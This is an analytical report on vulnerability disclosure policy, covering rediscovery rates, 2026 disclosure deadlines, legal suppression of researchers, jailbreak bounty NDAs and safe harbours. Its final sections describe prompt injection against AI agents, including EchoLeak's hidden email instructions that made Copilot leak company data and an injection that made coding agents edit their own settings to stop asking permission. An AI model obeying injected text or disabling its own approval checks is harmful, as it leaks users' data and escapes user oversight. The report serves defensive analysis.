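If 20% of flaws are rediscovered each year, shortening the private period from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of rediscovery in that period from 5% to 2%, which hardly justifies rushing a repair. If 50% are rediscovered each month, the chance falls from 88% to 50%. But the second finder may be harmless. If attackers find flaws at only a tenth of that monthly rate, the chance that an attacker finds a given flaw is about 19% in 90 days and 7% in 30.

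A shorter deadline helps less if most rediscovery happens early. For Chrome, 6.9% of flaws were reported again within one month and 9.5% within three. A 30-day deadline would therefore have avoided only about a quarter of the rediscoveries that happened within 90 days, compared with about two thirds if flaws were rediscovered at a constant rate. To avoid most rediscoveries, the vendor would have to fix the flaw within days.

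### Evidence from 2026

*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) started a discussion among open-source developers about whether embargoes still make sense. Jeremy Stanley handles vulnerability reports for several large projects, which were receiving so many reports from people using large language models (LLMs) that handling them privately was overwhelming. The projects already limited embargoes to 90 days. Stanley was tempted to stop keeping flaws found by LLMs secret, on the assumption that anyone else could easily find them too.

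Others gave some evidence for this. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaws during the embargo. Lang was replying to Jacob Bachmeyer, who thought developers should treat any flaw found by an LLM as already public. Bagnall (2026), who develops the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs had more than one report.

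Bagnall's remark is the nearest thing to a measured rate for 2026, but it is one person's estimate for one project, with no time period. It also isn't clearly higher than some older figures. Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that pay researchers for finding flaws, told Herr and colleagues in 2017 that 28.1% of the flaws in its second most severe category had duplicates. AI has probably made rediscovery more common, but nobody appears to have published data showing by how much.

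In another *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* post, an AI security vendor doubted that duplicates were common, because it had sent about a dozen reports to one major project and had not been told that any was a duplicate. If a third of flaws were reported twice and the rest once, a quarter of all reports would be duplicates, and the chance of seeing none in 12 reports would be only about 3%. But this is weak evidence, because overloaded maintainers may not tell each sender that a report is a duplicate.

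Dahlman (2026) argued in the same discussion that the answer depends on how someone found the flaw. Many other people could find a flaw that a small model found on a home computer, but fewer could find one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find. This seems right. As a rough test, the less a flaw cost to find, the less time finders should expect it to stay secret. That cost will fall as models improve, so a flaw that was expensive to find may be cheap to find a few months later.

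Older studies help explain why AI might increase rediscovery. Ozment lists researchers' use of similar tools among the likely causes of rediscovery, and many researchers now use the same few models. Under Rescorla's assumption that flaws are found at random, the chance of finding a particular flaw twice can't exceed the share of all flaws that people find. If AI raises the number found from 50 to 800 of a program's 1,000 flaws, this limit rises from 5% to 80%.

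More duplicate reports don't necessarily mean more attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that VulnCheck found confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, about the same rate as for other flaws. Some of the rest may be attacked later, or may already have been attacked without anyone detecting it.

### Finding a flaw from a rumour

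An embargo also fails if someone reveals enough for others to find the flaw. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, thinks very little information is now enough. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's account of sharing a security patch for discussion. About ten minutes later, his website was receiving probes for a particular type of weakness, which he took as a sign that automated programs were watching public code. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that his own AI agents could find the exploit when he told them only roughly what it was about.

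Madhavapeddy's experiment with his own agents is more convincing than the timing of the probes. Public websites receive automated probes all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence, and he would need to know how many similar probes arrived on an ordinary day. The experiment doesn't have this problem, but he is an expert on the code and may have given his agents better directions than an attacker would.

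If he is right, finders have less to gain from publishing only a flaw's general type, because anyone with a capable agent may be able to work out the method. Even naming the product could help attackers a little. Herr and colleagues noted in 2017 that after two Google researchers published several flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner, anyone following their work could guess that the scanner contained more. Project Zero's early announcements also name the product, which was less risky when searching a product for flaws took months of skilled work.

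Willison concludes that open source's existing embargo practices look incompatible with such fast discovery. Open-source developers usually discuss changes in public, so a patch can reveal a flaw before users can install the new version. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Madhavapeddy wants projects to patch and release faster.

### The deadlines announced in November 2026

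On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) announced Project Zero's new rules in *Policy and Disclosure*. The team now publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero has dropped the 14-day extension for vendors that have nearly finished a fix, and the 30 days it used to wait after a timely patch. It still makes exceptions for flaws that attackers are using, flaws already public and vendors that ask for publication, and may occasionally allow more time for hardware.

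Silvanovich argues that attackers now find and exploit flaws faster, and that several parties are more likely to find the same flaw. The team also has too many reports to negotiate over each one, because it finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Deciding whether a vendor had fixed a flaw often took several rounds of messages. A fixed date avoids that discussion, and both sides can automate it.

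Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. From 1 January 2027, vendors and maintainers will have 30 days to fix high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days to fix the rest, instead of 90 for both. Anthropic argues that the old deadlines were based on the assumptions that flaws are fixed at human speed and that rediscovery is unlikely. It says that models can now help write fixes and that it is seeing more rediscovery. It will also bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30. It allows more time for flaws in critical infrastructure or technical standards, and the new deadlines don't cover AI-found flaws that no person has reviewed.

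Project Zero doesn't wait for users to install a patch before it publishes. Anthropic waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45. The table shows the day of publication for a serious flaw.

| Vendor's patch | Project Zero before November 2026 | Project Zero now | Project Zero from January 2028 | Anthropic from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 90 | Day 30 | Day 40 |
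| Day 25 | Day 55 | Day 90 | Day 30 | Day 55 |
| None | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

For now, Project Zero's change gives users more time to install a patch when the vendor releases it quickly, unless the vendor asks for earlier publication. But if the vendor takes 80 days, users have only 10 days to install the patch, down from 30.

Silvanovich defends this by saying that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so waiting gives users a false sense of secrecy. That is a good reason not to rely on the wait, but a weaker reason to abandon it, because it still protects users from attackers who can't study a patch themselves. The delay also does fairly little harm, since the patch is already available and the wait mainly affects people who want to study the flaw or write tools to detect attacks.

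The policies also differ on whether severity should affect the deadline. Project Zero ignores severity because, in its view, it affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. In Bugcrowd's data, researchers rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws and 28.1% of those in the next category, which suggests that severity does affect discovery. Even so, a deadline should reflect damage as well as likelihood. If a serious flaw would do ten times as much harm as a minor one, the vendor should fix it first, even if the minor one is nearly twice as likely to be rediscovered. Anthropic's two deadlines encourage this, while Project Zero's single deadline doesn't. But Project Zero has less need to distinguish between flaws, because it reports only those of substantial severity.

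### Objections from vendors and maintainers

Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports the most flaws to. Their main concern was that a sudden change would give attackers details of unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their processes. They also warned that engineers would work on Project Zero's reports ahead of more severe flaws reported by others, and that some vendors might decide they couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying. Silvanovich describes the gradual reduction as a response to these concerns.

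A gradual change gives vendors time to hire people and release updates more often. Silvanovich calls the schedule "challenging but realistic". However, it won't help if vendors still can't fix flaws within 30 days in 2028.

Open-source maintainers can hire fewer people. Dahlman argues that AI speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them, and that any change to embargoes should take this into account. Dropping the embargo slows maintainers down by interrupting them more often, and they still have just as many flaws to fix. Dahlman would therefore save urgent requests for real emergencies. Lucas Holt, whom Stanley quotes and agrees with, asks anyone who publishes a flaw found by AI to include a possible patch.

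Anthropic promises to include a patch or other mitigation where possible, and to agree on a manageable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many reports. It left some serious flaws unpublished after its old deadline passed and is now giving maintainers another 30 days, so they could reasonably doubt that it will enforce the new deadline.

Bagnall argues for keeping some coordination for a different reason. LLMs make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, so the first vendor to fix a shared flaw may expose other vendors' users. Vendors therefore have a reason to release their fixes together, even though faster rediscovery is a reason to shorten the embargo.

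### OpenAI's plan for flaws in widely used software

OpenAI's plan of October 2026 gives more weight to preparing everyone before release. It followed a two-month effort to fix serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, the security firm Calif found one of the flaws with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported the same one. The plan has five stages:

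- Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, build a fix and use AI models to look for ways around it.
- Selected organisations prepare. For example, a hosting company might test a temporary defence.
- The group brings in government agencies.
- Once the plans for the fix and its publication are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
- After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

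Maintainers decide who hears about a flaw early, based on whether an organisation can protect others, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Some recipients get only signs of an attack to look for, while others get a working exploit. The maintainers reconsider their timetable if attackers use the flaw, someone leaks it, a public patch reveals it or the repair stalls.

This could protect far more people than a patch that arrives without warning, since a hosting company can defend thousands of websites at once. But the plan needs time and trust, and there may not be enough of either. The PHP response took twice the 30 days that Anthropic will soon allow for most serious flaws. Each additional organisation could also leak, and if Madhavapeddy is right, even a vague leak could be enough to reveal the flaw. OpenAI acknowledges that limited details can do this. It hasn't settled how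 long the private period should be, and has asked maintainers, researchers and operators for advice.

### A model of the best private period

In 2004, Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu built a mathematical model of how long to wait before publishing a flaw, which Ozment summarises. In the model, a coordinator such as CERT/CC threatens to publish on a certain day. The vendor would rather develop the patch slowly because that is cheaper, but the chance that an attacker has found the flaw grows over time.

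They concluded that neither immediate publication nor permanent secrecy is best for society, and that the deadline should be shorter than the vendor would like. This result held when they allowed for users who don't install patches. Ozment criticized them for not weighing the harm of early publication against the risk of rediscovery.

The invented vendor from the discussion of patch times can show how the two interact. As before, a repair that takes t days costs 900,000/t dollars, and the vendor bears a quarter of its customers' losses. This time, customers lose nothing until an attacker finds the flaw, then lose $1,000 a day, or $4,000 a day once the flaw is public, until the patch ships. If attackers find a secret flaw at a daily rate r, the chance that an attacker has found it by day t is 1 − e^(−rt).

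One more day of work saves the vendor about 900,000/t² dollars. Without a deadline, the vendor ships the patch when this saving equals the vendor's share of the day's expected loss, 250 × (1 − e^(−rt)). The vendor and customers together do best if the patch ships when the saving equals the whole expected loss, 1,000 × (1 − e^(−rt)).

| Chance that an attacker finds the flaw | Vendor ships without a deadline | Best deadline |
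|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | Day 184 | Day 115 |
| A third in 90 days | Day 100 | Day 61 |
| 50% a month | Day 68 | Day 39 |

Faster rediscovery shortens the best deadline, as Project Zero and Anthropic argue. But the deadline falls by only two thirds when attackers become nearly 40 times faster, because rushing gets increasingly expensive. The vendor also speeds up even without a deadline, since it expects to bear some of the losses from attacks that come sooner.

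These deadlines work because meeting them costs the vendor less than missing them. If the repair instead costs ten times as much and attackers find half of all secret flaws each month, the best deadline is about 100 days. If the finder insists on 30 days, the vendor misses the deadline and ships the fix on day 95, and customers lose about $268,000. They would lose about $148,000 with no deadline and about $61,000 with a 100-day deadline. Vendors described this danger to Project Zero, and it applies even more to volunteers who bear little of their users' losses.

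If AI instead made the original repair ten times cheaper and the rate of rediscovery stayed the same, the best deadline would be about 17 days. Whether 30 days is reasonable therefore depends as much on how quickly AI helps people fix flaws as on how quickly it helps people find them. Anthropic is optimistic about AI's help with fixes, but Dahlman is not.

Ozment also describes a model by Hasan Cavusoglu, Huseyin Cavusoglu and Srinivasan Raghunathan, who found that no single policy is always best and that the coordinator should adjust the deadline to the cost of the patch, the risk from the flaw and the people who use the product. When a flaw affects several vendors, no deadline can guarantee that all of them will release a patch. Project Zero's uniform deadline doesn't account for most of these factors, but the team no longer has time to negotiate a separate deadline for each flaw.

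The models are less useful for AI agents, partly because they assume that a vendor can finish a patch if it spends enough, which may not be true of prompt injection. Arora, Telang and Xu also disagree with Ozment about new products. They would allow vendors more time, because attackers haven't yet learned how a new product works, whereas Ozment expects several people to find its most obvious flaws soon after release. Ozment's view seems more plausible for an email agent that anyone can sign up for and attack in plain English. The vendor could check by counting the reports that repeat a known attack and noting how many days after the first report each one arrived.

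## What happens when findings are suppressed

A disclosure deadline has little effect on a vendor that can forbid publication, and vendors have tried to do so by suing finders, pressuring their employers and asking them to sign contracts. In six well-known disputes between 2001 and 2013, the research came out every time, though one paper was two years late. But surveys of researchers suggest that suppression often works when the dispute stays private.

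### Six disputes

| Research | Who objected, and why | When it came out | Fix | Attacks linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felten, music watermarks, 2001 | Record industry: contract and copyright law | Online before he withdrew it, presented four months later | None known | None known |
| Lynn, Cisco routers, 2005 | Cisco and his employer: proprietary information | On the planned day | About three months before the talk | None known |
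| MIT students, Boston fares, 2008 | Transit authority: hacking law, no time to fix | Before the court order | Cards still clonable in 2023 | Extent of fraud unknown |
| Radboud University, NXP chip, 2008 | NXP: danger to customers | On schedule | Replacement cards, over years | Some fare fraud |
| Jack, cash machines, 2009 | A manufacturer: no time to fix | One year late | Before the talk | Similar thefts, link unknown |
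| Garcia and colleagues, car keys, 2013 | Volkswagen: confidential information, car theft | Two years late | None for most cars already sold | Unknown |

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of record and technology companies, challenged the public to break several systems for protecting digital music. When Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, and his colleagues wrote a paper on how to do it, the music industry tried to suppress their work. Writing for SDMI on the letterhead of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), Oppenheim (2001), in *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, warned Felten that publication would violate the challenge's rules and threatened action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law against getting around copy protection. One of the systems was already in commercial use, and Oppenheim argued that publishing the method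 would let people attack real recordings, not just the samples SDMI had supplied.

Felten withdrew the paper on the day of the workshop, but a copy had been on the web for almost a week (Felten, 2001). His team sued for the right to publish and presented the paper in August. IT World Canada reported that Felten called this a partial victory because he expected the industry to keep trying. The RIAA denied that it would have sued him. *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al*, by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), calls that denial implausible, though the EFF represented the researchers. A federal court dismissed the researchers' case in November, so the next researcher to get such a letter still wouldn't know whether the threat was sound. SDMI's members couldn't agree to adopt any of the systems and suspended their deliberations, the trade magazine TWICE reported.

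Michael Lynn's employer, Internet Security Systems (ISS), withdrew his talk on Cisco routers two days before it was due at the Black Hat conference in July 2005. Cisco employees tore its pages out of the printed proceedings. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway, showing that an attacker could run programs on a router, which many specialists had thought impossible. The next day he accepted a permanent injunction against spreading the material, according to The Register's *Settlement reached in Cisco flaw dispute* (2005).

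Cisco objected that Lynn had used illegally obtained proprietary information. According to Cisco's *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005), the company and ISS had prepared a replacement talk that described the flaw without helping anyone exploit it, but were told they couldn't present it. The replacement talk was a reasonable offer and close to what CERT/CC calls limited disclosure.

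Cisco's handling of the flaw is harder to defend. eWeek's *Lessons to Learn from Cisco vs. Lynn* reports that, according to the company, its new router software had contained a fix since April. But Cisco (2005) published its security advisory on 29 July, two days after the talk. For about three months, customers could have installed the fix but had no public advisory telling them to. According to the advisory, the attack works only from the router's local network, so this flaw alone probably couldn't have caused the router worm that Lynn feared.

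In Boston, a lawsuit over a planned talk about an attack on the subway fare system revealed the attack. Three MIT students planned to explain how to ride the subway without paying, in a talk at the DEFCON conference in August 2008. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) sued them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The MBTA complained that the students would teach the method before it could fix the flaws, according to Associated Press' *Court blocks subway hack showing* (2008). JOLT Digest's *Mass. Bay Transp. Auth. v. Anderson* records that a judge barred the students from giving out information that would "assist another in any material way" to attack the fare system.

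By then people already had the slides. The MBTA had also attached the students' confidential report to its court filing, and the report was more detailed than the talk, according to *The MBTA versus (Student) Security Researchers* (2008). MIT's student newspaper, *The Tech* (2008), reported that the public court papers contained enough detail to repeat the attack.

The MBTA's complaint about timing was fair, since it did not meet the students until the week of the conference. The students refused to hand over their slides and promised a three-page summary instead, according to the Digital Media Law Project. But a filing in *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson et al* points out that the only official who had spoken to them said he had asked only for a summary, due on 18 August, after the conference.

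The court lifted the gag order after ten days and refused to keep the students quiet for the five months that the MBTA said it needed for repairs (Claburn, 2008, *Judge Lifts Gag Order On Student Subway Hackers*). In 2023 four teenagers cloned the MBTA's cards, and one of them said the system was as open as it had been 15 years earlier (GBH, 2023, *Four teens hacked the MBTA for free rides*). If so, another five months of silence would have achieved very little.

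Boston's reusable fare card contained the MIFARE Classic, a chip made by the Dutch company NXP. Researchers at Radboud University who had broken the chip's encryption told NXP and the Dutch government in March 2008. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to block their paper because its customers couldn't replace their cards and readers quickly. The court refused in July, reasoning that any damage would come from the sale of a flawed chip and not from the paper. The researchers published in October. NXP's customers therefore had about seven months' warning, enough time to post guards or add other checks but not to replace every card.

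Barnaby Jack's case is a better argument for delay. He planned a talk at Black Hat in 2009 on how to make a cash machine dispense its money. His employer, Juniper Networks, withdrew the talk after a manufacturer asked for more time to protect its customers. Jack gave the talk a year later, after he had changed jobs and the makers of the two machines he attacked had issued fixes. Criminals were already infecting cash machines with other malware in 2009, so later thefts don't show that his talk did harm.

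Delaying publication helped car owners much less. Flavio Garcia, who had also worked on the NXP chip, and two colleagues found weaknesses in a chip that prevents a car from starting without its key. In June 2013 Volkswagen persuaded the High Court in London to stop them from publishing the details, arguing that the paper would help criminals steal cars and that the researchers had extracted a secret algorithm from software of doubtful origin. The researchers published in 2015 with one sentence removed. The two-year delay may have held off some thieves, but it didn't lead to a repair for cars already on the road, because the weakness was in the hardware of keys and cars and Volkswagen couldn't fix it with a software update.

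A vendor that asks for delay should be able to say what it will do with the time. The cash-machine makers needed time to finish a repair. The MBTA asked for five months but evidently had no repair it could finish in that time.

### Why the known cases are misleading

These six disputes became public because someone refused to keep quiet, so they don't show how often threats work. If vendors threatened 100 researchers, 90 might delete their notes and tell nobody, while the other ten published and made the news. Anyone who studied only those ten would wrongly conclude that threats never work.

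These cases also lack a comparison group, so nobody knows how many cash machines criminals would have emptied if Jack had spoken in 2009, or how many cars they would have stolen if Garcia had published in 2013. In the table, "none known" mostly means that nobody counted.

Some researchers keep quiet even though nobody has threatened them. Niels Ferguson withheld the details of his attack on Intel's video encryption because he sometimes travelled to the United States and feared arrest or a lawsuit there. The programmer Alan Cox told the court in Felten's case that, for a similar reason, he was unwilling to help select papers for a US security conference. Both cases are on record only because the two men chose to make public statements.

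### How often threats silence researchers

Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, keeps *Research Threats*, a public list of legal threats against them. The list had 75 confirmed incidents by July 2026. It can't show how common threats are, and it includes some disputes that have little to do with vulnerabilities, such as one over the use of the chip designer Arm's name in web addresses.

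The true number of legal threats is certainly much higher than the public list shows. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists, and about half said they had received a legal threat. Of those, 27% reported three or four threats and 15% reported five or more, so these roughly 59 people must have received at least 125 threats between them, well over the total on the public list. Doe and Whittaker advertised for volunteers, so people who had been threatened were probably more likely to answer.

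In that survey, 63% of the people who received a threat didn't retract or change their work. Up to 37% did, which is a high rate given that the threat was often just an email. Some said their employer made the decision because it didn't want to fight a lawsuit.

Threats may have a larger effect on what researchers decide to study. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) is based on usable answers from 110 of the 1,369 people invited. Only two had ever been defendants in court and 22% had received a threat, but more than 38% agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a particular product. One wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade", and another had destroyed their notes. Since so few of those invited took part, the respondents may have been unusually worried about the law.

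Secret findings can also leak or be sold. *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) reports interviews with researchers in the US and Britain who had dealt with legal risk. A summary of the study, *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), describes people who stockpile vulnerabilities because they are afraid to report them. A stranger offered one of them a large sum for the stockpile and a promise of silence. The researcher reports being tempted but refusing. The study can't show how common this is, because it interviewed only people who had already faced legal risk. But it suggests that a threat meant to keep a flaw from criminals can leave it unrepaired and at risk of being sold.

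Legal threats may also discourage the private reports that vendors say they want. In 2016 a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, published *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, a survey of 414 researchers. It found that 92% generally practised some form of coordinated disclosure, but 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. Only 4% said they typically kept their findings to themselves, so most researchers who fear legal action evidently still report at least some of what they find. The group warns, however, that its sample probably favoured people who already knew about disclosure.

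A private report with a deadline doesn't always protect the finder. Four students in Malta told FreeHour about flaws in its timetable app, gave it 90 days to fix them and asked whether they might get a bounty. Police searched three of their homes and took their computers. The company said lawyers had advised it to report the email as a potential threat, partly because it mentioned payment and set a deadline. Both are normal in coordinated disclosure, but a company that has never received such a report can mistake them for blackmail.

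Vendors have a stronger case when someone publishes working exploits before a patch exists, which even Schneier considers irresponsible. In May 2026 a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse did this with several Windows flaws. Microsoft responded by mentioning its Digital Crimes Unit and possible cooperation with police. Other researchers took this as a threat, and Microsoft later said it didn't intend to pursue anyone solely for legitimate research.

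Researchers who ask for permission before testing a product may not get an answer. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues had four researchers ask 75 companies for permission to test a product. Fifteen agreed and five refused. Most of the others never replied or never gave a clear answer, though six conversations ended because the study's rules didn't allow telephone calls. Four of the companies that agreed wanted editorial control over the published findings. After the study excluded unclear cases, academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and independent researchers from 2 of 20. Each group had only two people, so their personal reputations could explain part of the difference, but independent researchers also have no university lawyers to call on.

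### Confidentiality agreements for AI jailbreaks

Park and Thomas's interviewees named contracts as a legal risk more often than any anti-hacking law. The largest AI companies also use contracts to control what outsiders say about jailbreaks.

OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each company chooses its participants and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the terms. At OpenAI, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Anthropic's participants may not disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent".

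These agreements could suppress findings far more effectively than the lawsuits did. The MBTA had to persuade a judge in public, and its order lasted ten days. An NDA lets a company keep a finding secret without persuading a judge or revealing that there is anything to hide. Researchers who sign have at least agreed to the terms and may be paid. But according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, people who decline the terms or whom the company rejects have no safe way to report a weapons-related jailbreak directly to the company.

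Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that the companies grade the reports themselves, using criteria that participants can't see. A company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". They want published criteria, an independent appeal, and exceptions to the NDAs so that researchers can warn governments and other affected companies.

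Besides the risks of an early leak and a black-market sale, companies have to consider that publishing a jailbreak prompt could help attackers find a new one, even after the original is blocked. A software patch usually removes the bug, but a company that has blocked one jailbreak may still be vulnerable to a reworded version. This justifies keeping prompts and dangerous outputs secret for a long time, but not hiding how many reports of universal jailbreaks a company received last year or how long it took to block them.

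Anthropic already runs a more open programme for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. It doesn't pay for submissions, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA and may also report it to other vendors. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened this channel because of outside pressure, after the US government reportedly had access to Fable 5 suspended within days of its launch. That is plausible, but they don't rule out that severity played a part. Publishing a cyber jailbreak can help network defenders, who can often respond faster than anyone could to a new biological weapon. The requirement to agree on timing could also become a veto unless Anthropic commits to a latest publication date.

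Comparing the two programmes could test whether NDAs are necessary. Anthropic could publish how many valid reports each receives, how quickly it blocks the reported jailbreaks, and how many of them leak before it blocks them. If the open channel attracted more valid reports with no more leaks, the argument for permanent silence would be much weaker, at least for cyber jailbreaks.

### Safe harbour for AI research

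A company can stop someone's research on a hosted agent without suing them, by closing their account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked AI companies to make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the company's vulnerability disclosure policy. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend their accounts for that research.

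An attacker can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let independent organisations, such as universities, vet applicants, or at least give suspended users an explanation and a fair appeal. Vetting in advance seems safer for the most dangerous tests, since an appeal comes only after the company has seen the suspicious requests. An appeal is more useful to someone who finds a flaw by accident.

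Companies have adopted safe harbours unevenly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that probing a model for harmful outputs still violates companies' usage policies, and that existing safe harbours may not clearly cover this testing because many security programmes exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic's cyber channel helps researchers report a jailbreak they already have, but a safe harbour would also protect the testing needed to find one.

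State legislators haven't filled the gap in legal protection for researchers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI in seven states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They require large developers to take steps such as publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. None creates an offence for researchers, and none contains a safe harbour for good-faith security research that uses an advanced model.

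Disclose.io worries that the bills will indirectly make research harder. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, even from someone hired to test a client's network. Michigan's bill covers an attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", whether or not anyone authorised it. The bills concern disasters, with thresholds such as 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, so they don't apply to ordinary testing. But a developer can't easily tell which requests might contribute to a disaster, so it may refuse them all.

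Disclose.io presents this as an inference, and it may be hard to confirm because AI companies were already refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. Connecticut's law reduces the problem by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes tests that the network's owner has approved. But a developer can still treat the tester as a criminal and close their account.

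A badly written safe harbour could itself suppress findings. The legal protection that Longpre and colleagues propose depends on researchers following the company's disclosure policy. If that policy permanently forbids publication, researchers would have to give up publishing to be protected from a lawsuit. A legislature could prevent this by protecting anyone who publishes after a fixed period, with an exception for details that would help someone build a weapon.

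## Reporting flaws in AI agents: what can be fixed, and by whom

Legal protection makes it safer to report a flaw, but the report only helps users if somebody can fix the flaw and chooses to. The vendor can fix a bug in the email agent's server. Vulnerability to prompt injection is harder to fix, because the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent and the customer can each reduce the risk, but none of them can remove it.

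### Why prompt injection has no complete patch

The email agent's model processes the vendor's instructions, the customer's request and strangers' messages as one sequence of text, so it has no equivalent of the parameterised queries that stop SQL injection. Vendors mark where each part begins and train the model to ignore instructions inside an email. But the model learns to do this only from examples and no program enforces it, so an unusual message can still change what the agent does.

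Vendors can still fix individual cases. CyberScoop reports that the security firm Aikido found a way for outsiders to pass instructions to AI tools that help manage software projects. Google fixed its tool after Aikido reported the problem.

Suppose a vendor's training cuts the success rate of injected messages from 20% to 1%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends ten messages now has a 10% chance of at least one success, down from 89%. But an attacker who sends 100 still has a 63% chance, and email costs almost nothing to send.

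### Fixes in the model, in filters and in permissions

| Where the fix goes | What it does | Who can make it | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Training makes the model less likely to obey text it reads | The company that trained it | Some wordings still work |
| A filter | A separate classifier blocks suspicious inputs or outputs | The model's developer or the agent's vendor | Reworded attacks may pass, and some harmless requests fail |
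| Permissions | The agent can't take certain actions, or must ask first | The agent's vendor, sometimes the customer | The attacker can still misuse whatever the agent may do |

Retraining the model can protect every agent built on it, once their vendors switch to the new version. A filter is usually quicker to change. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes training a new classifier against one reported jailbreak in about two weeks. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but harmless coding requests are also blocked more often than before.

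Permissions are the only one of these defences that still works when the model follows an attacker's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta" in which an agent can read private data, read text from strangers, and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents an attacker from stealing data this way, but an email agent needs all three to do its job.

A compromise is to make the agent ask before it does anything risky. The security company Tenable (2025) suggested this to the makers of Windsurf, a coding agent, for a tool that reads web addresses. But a user who approves fifty harmless requests a day may approve the next one without reading it. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how an injected instruction could also make some coding agents change their own settings so that they stopped asking.

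A programmer can fix that last problem with an ordinary patch that stops the agent from editing its settings. Many prompt injections depend on a step like this. A report is more useful if it names the step that a programmer could block, as well as the text that misled the model. The vendor could then fix something, even if the vendor is right that nobody can solve prompt injection in general.

### Hosted agents and open-weight models

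A vendor can repair a hosted agent for everyone at once. According to Information Security Buzz, Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, on its own servers in May 2025, and users didn't have to do anything.

Software on people's own computers takes longer to update. On 7 July 2025, researchers at AimLabs reported a prompt injection flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. CyberScoop reports that Cursor patched it in an update the next day, but that all earlier versions remained vulnerable.

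A developer that has released a model's weights can't recall them. It can publish a better-trained version, but people can keep using the old one, remove its filters or retrain it to stop refusing.

This is a bigger problem for jailbreaks than for prompt injections. A company that runs an email agent on an open-weight model wants to stop prompt injection, because the victims are its own customers. When told about a flaw, it can add a filter or restrict the agent's permissions. Someone who wants to jailbreak an open-weight model can run a copy without filters. A private period gives companies that host the model for others time to add a filter, but it doesn't lead to a fix for the copies.

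### EchoLeak: five months from report to publication

Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in January 2025 and told Microsoft. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. Copilot could later read that email while answering a question and leak material from the company's messages, spreadsheets or chats. The employee didn't have to click on anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

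Microsoft finished the repair in May, and Aim published the details on 11 June (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*, Aim delayed publication until Microsoft had fixed all the risks, and Microsoft said no customers were affected.

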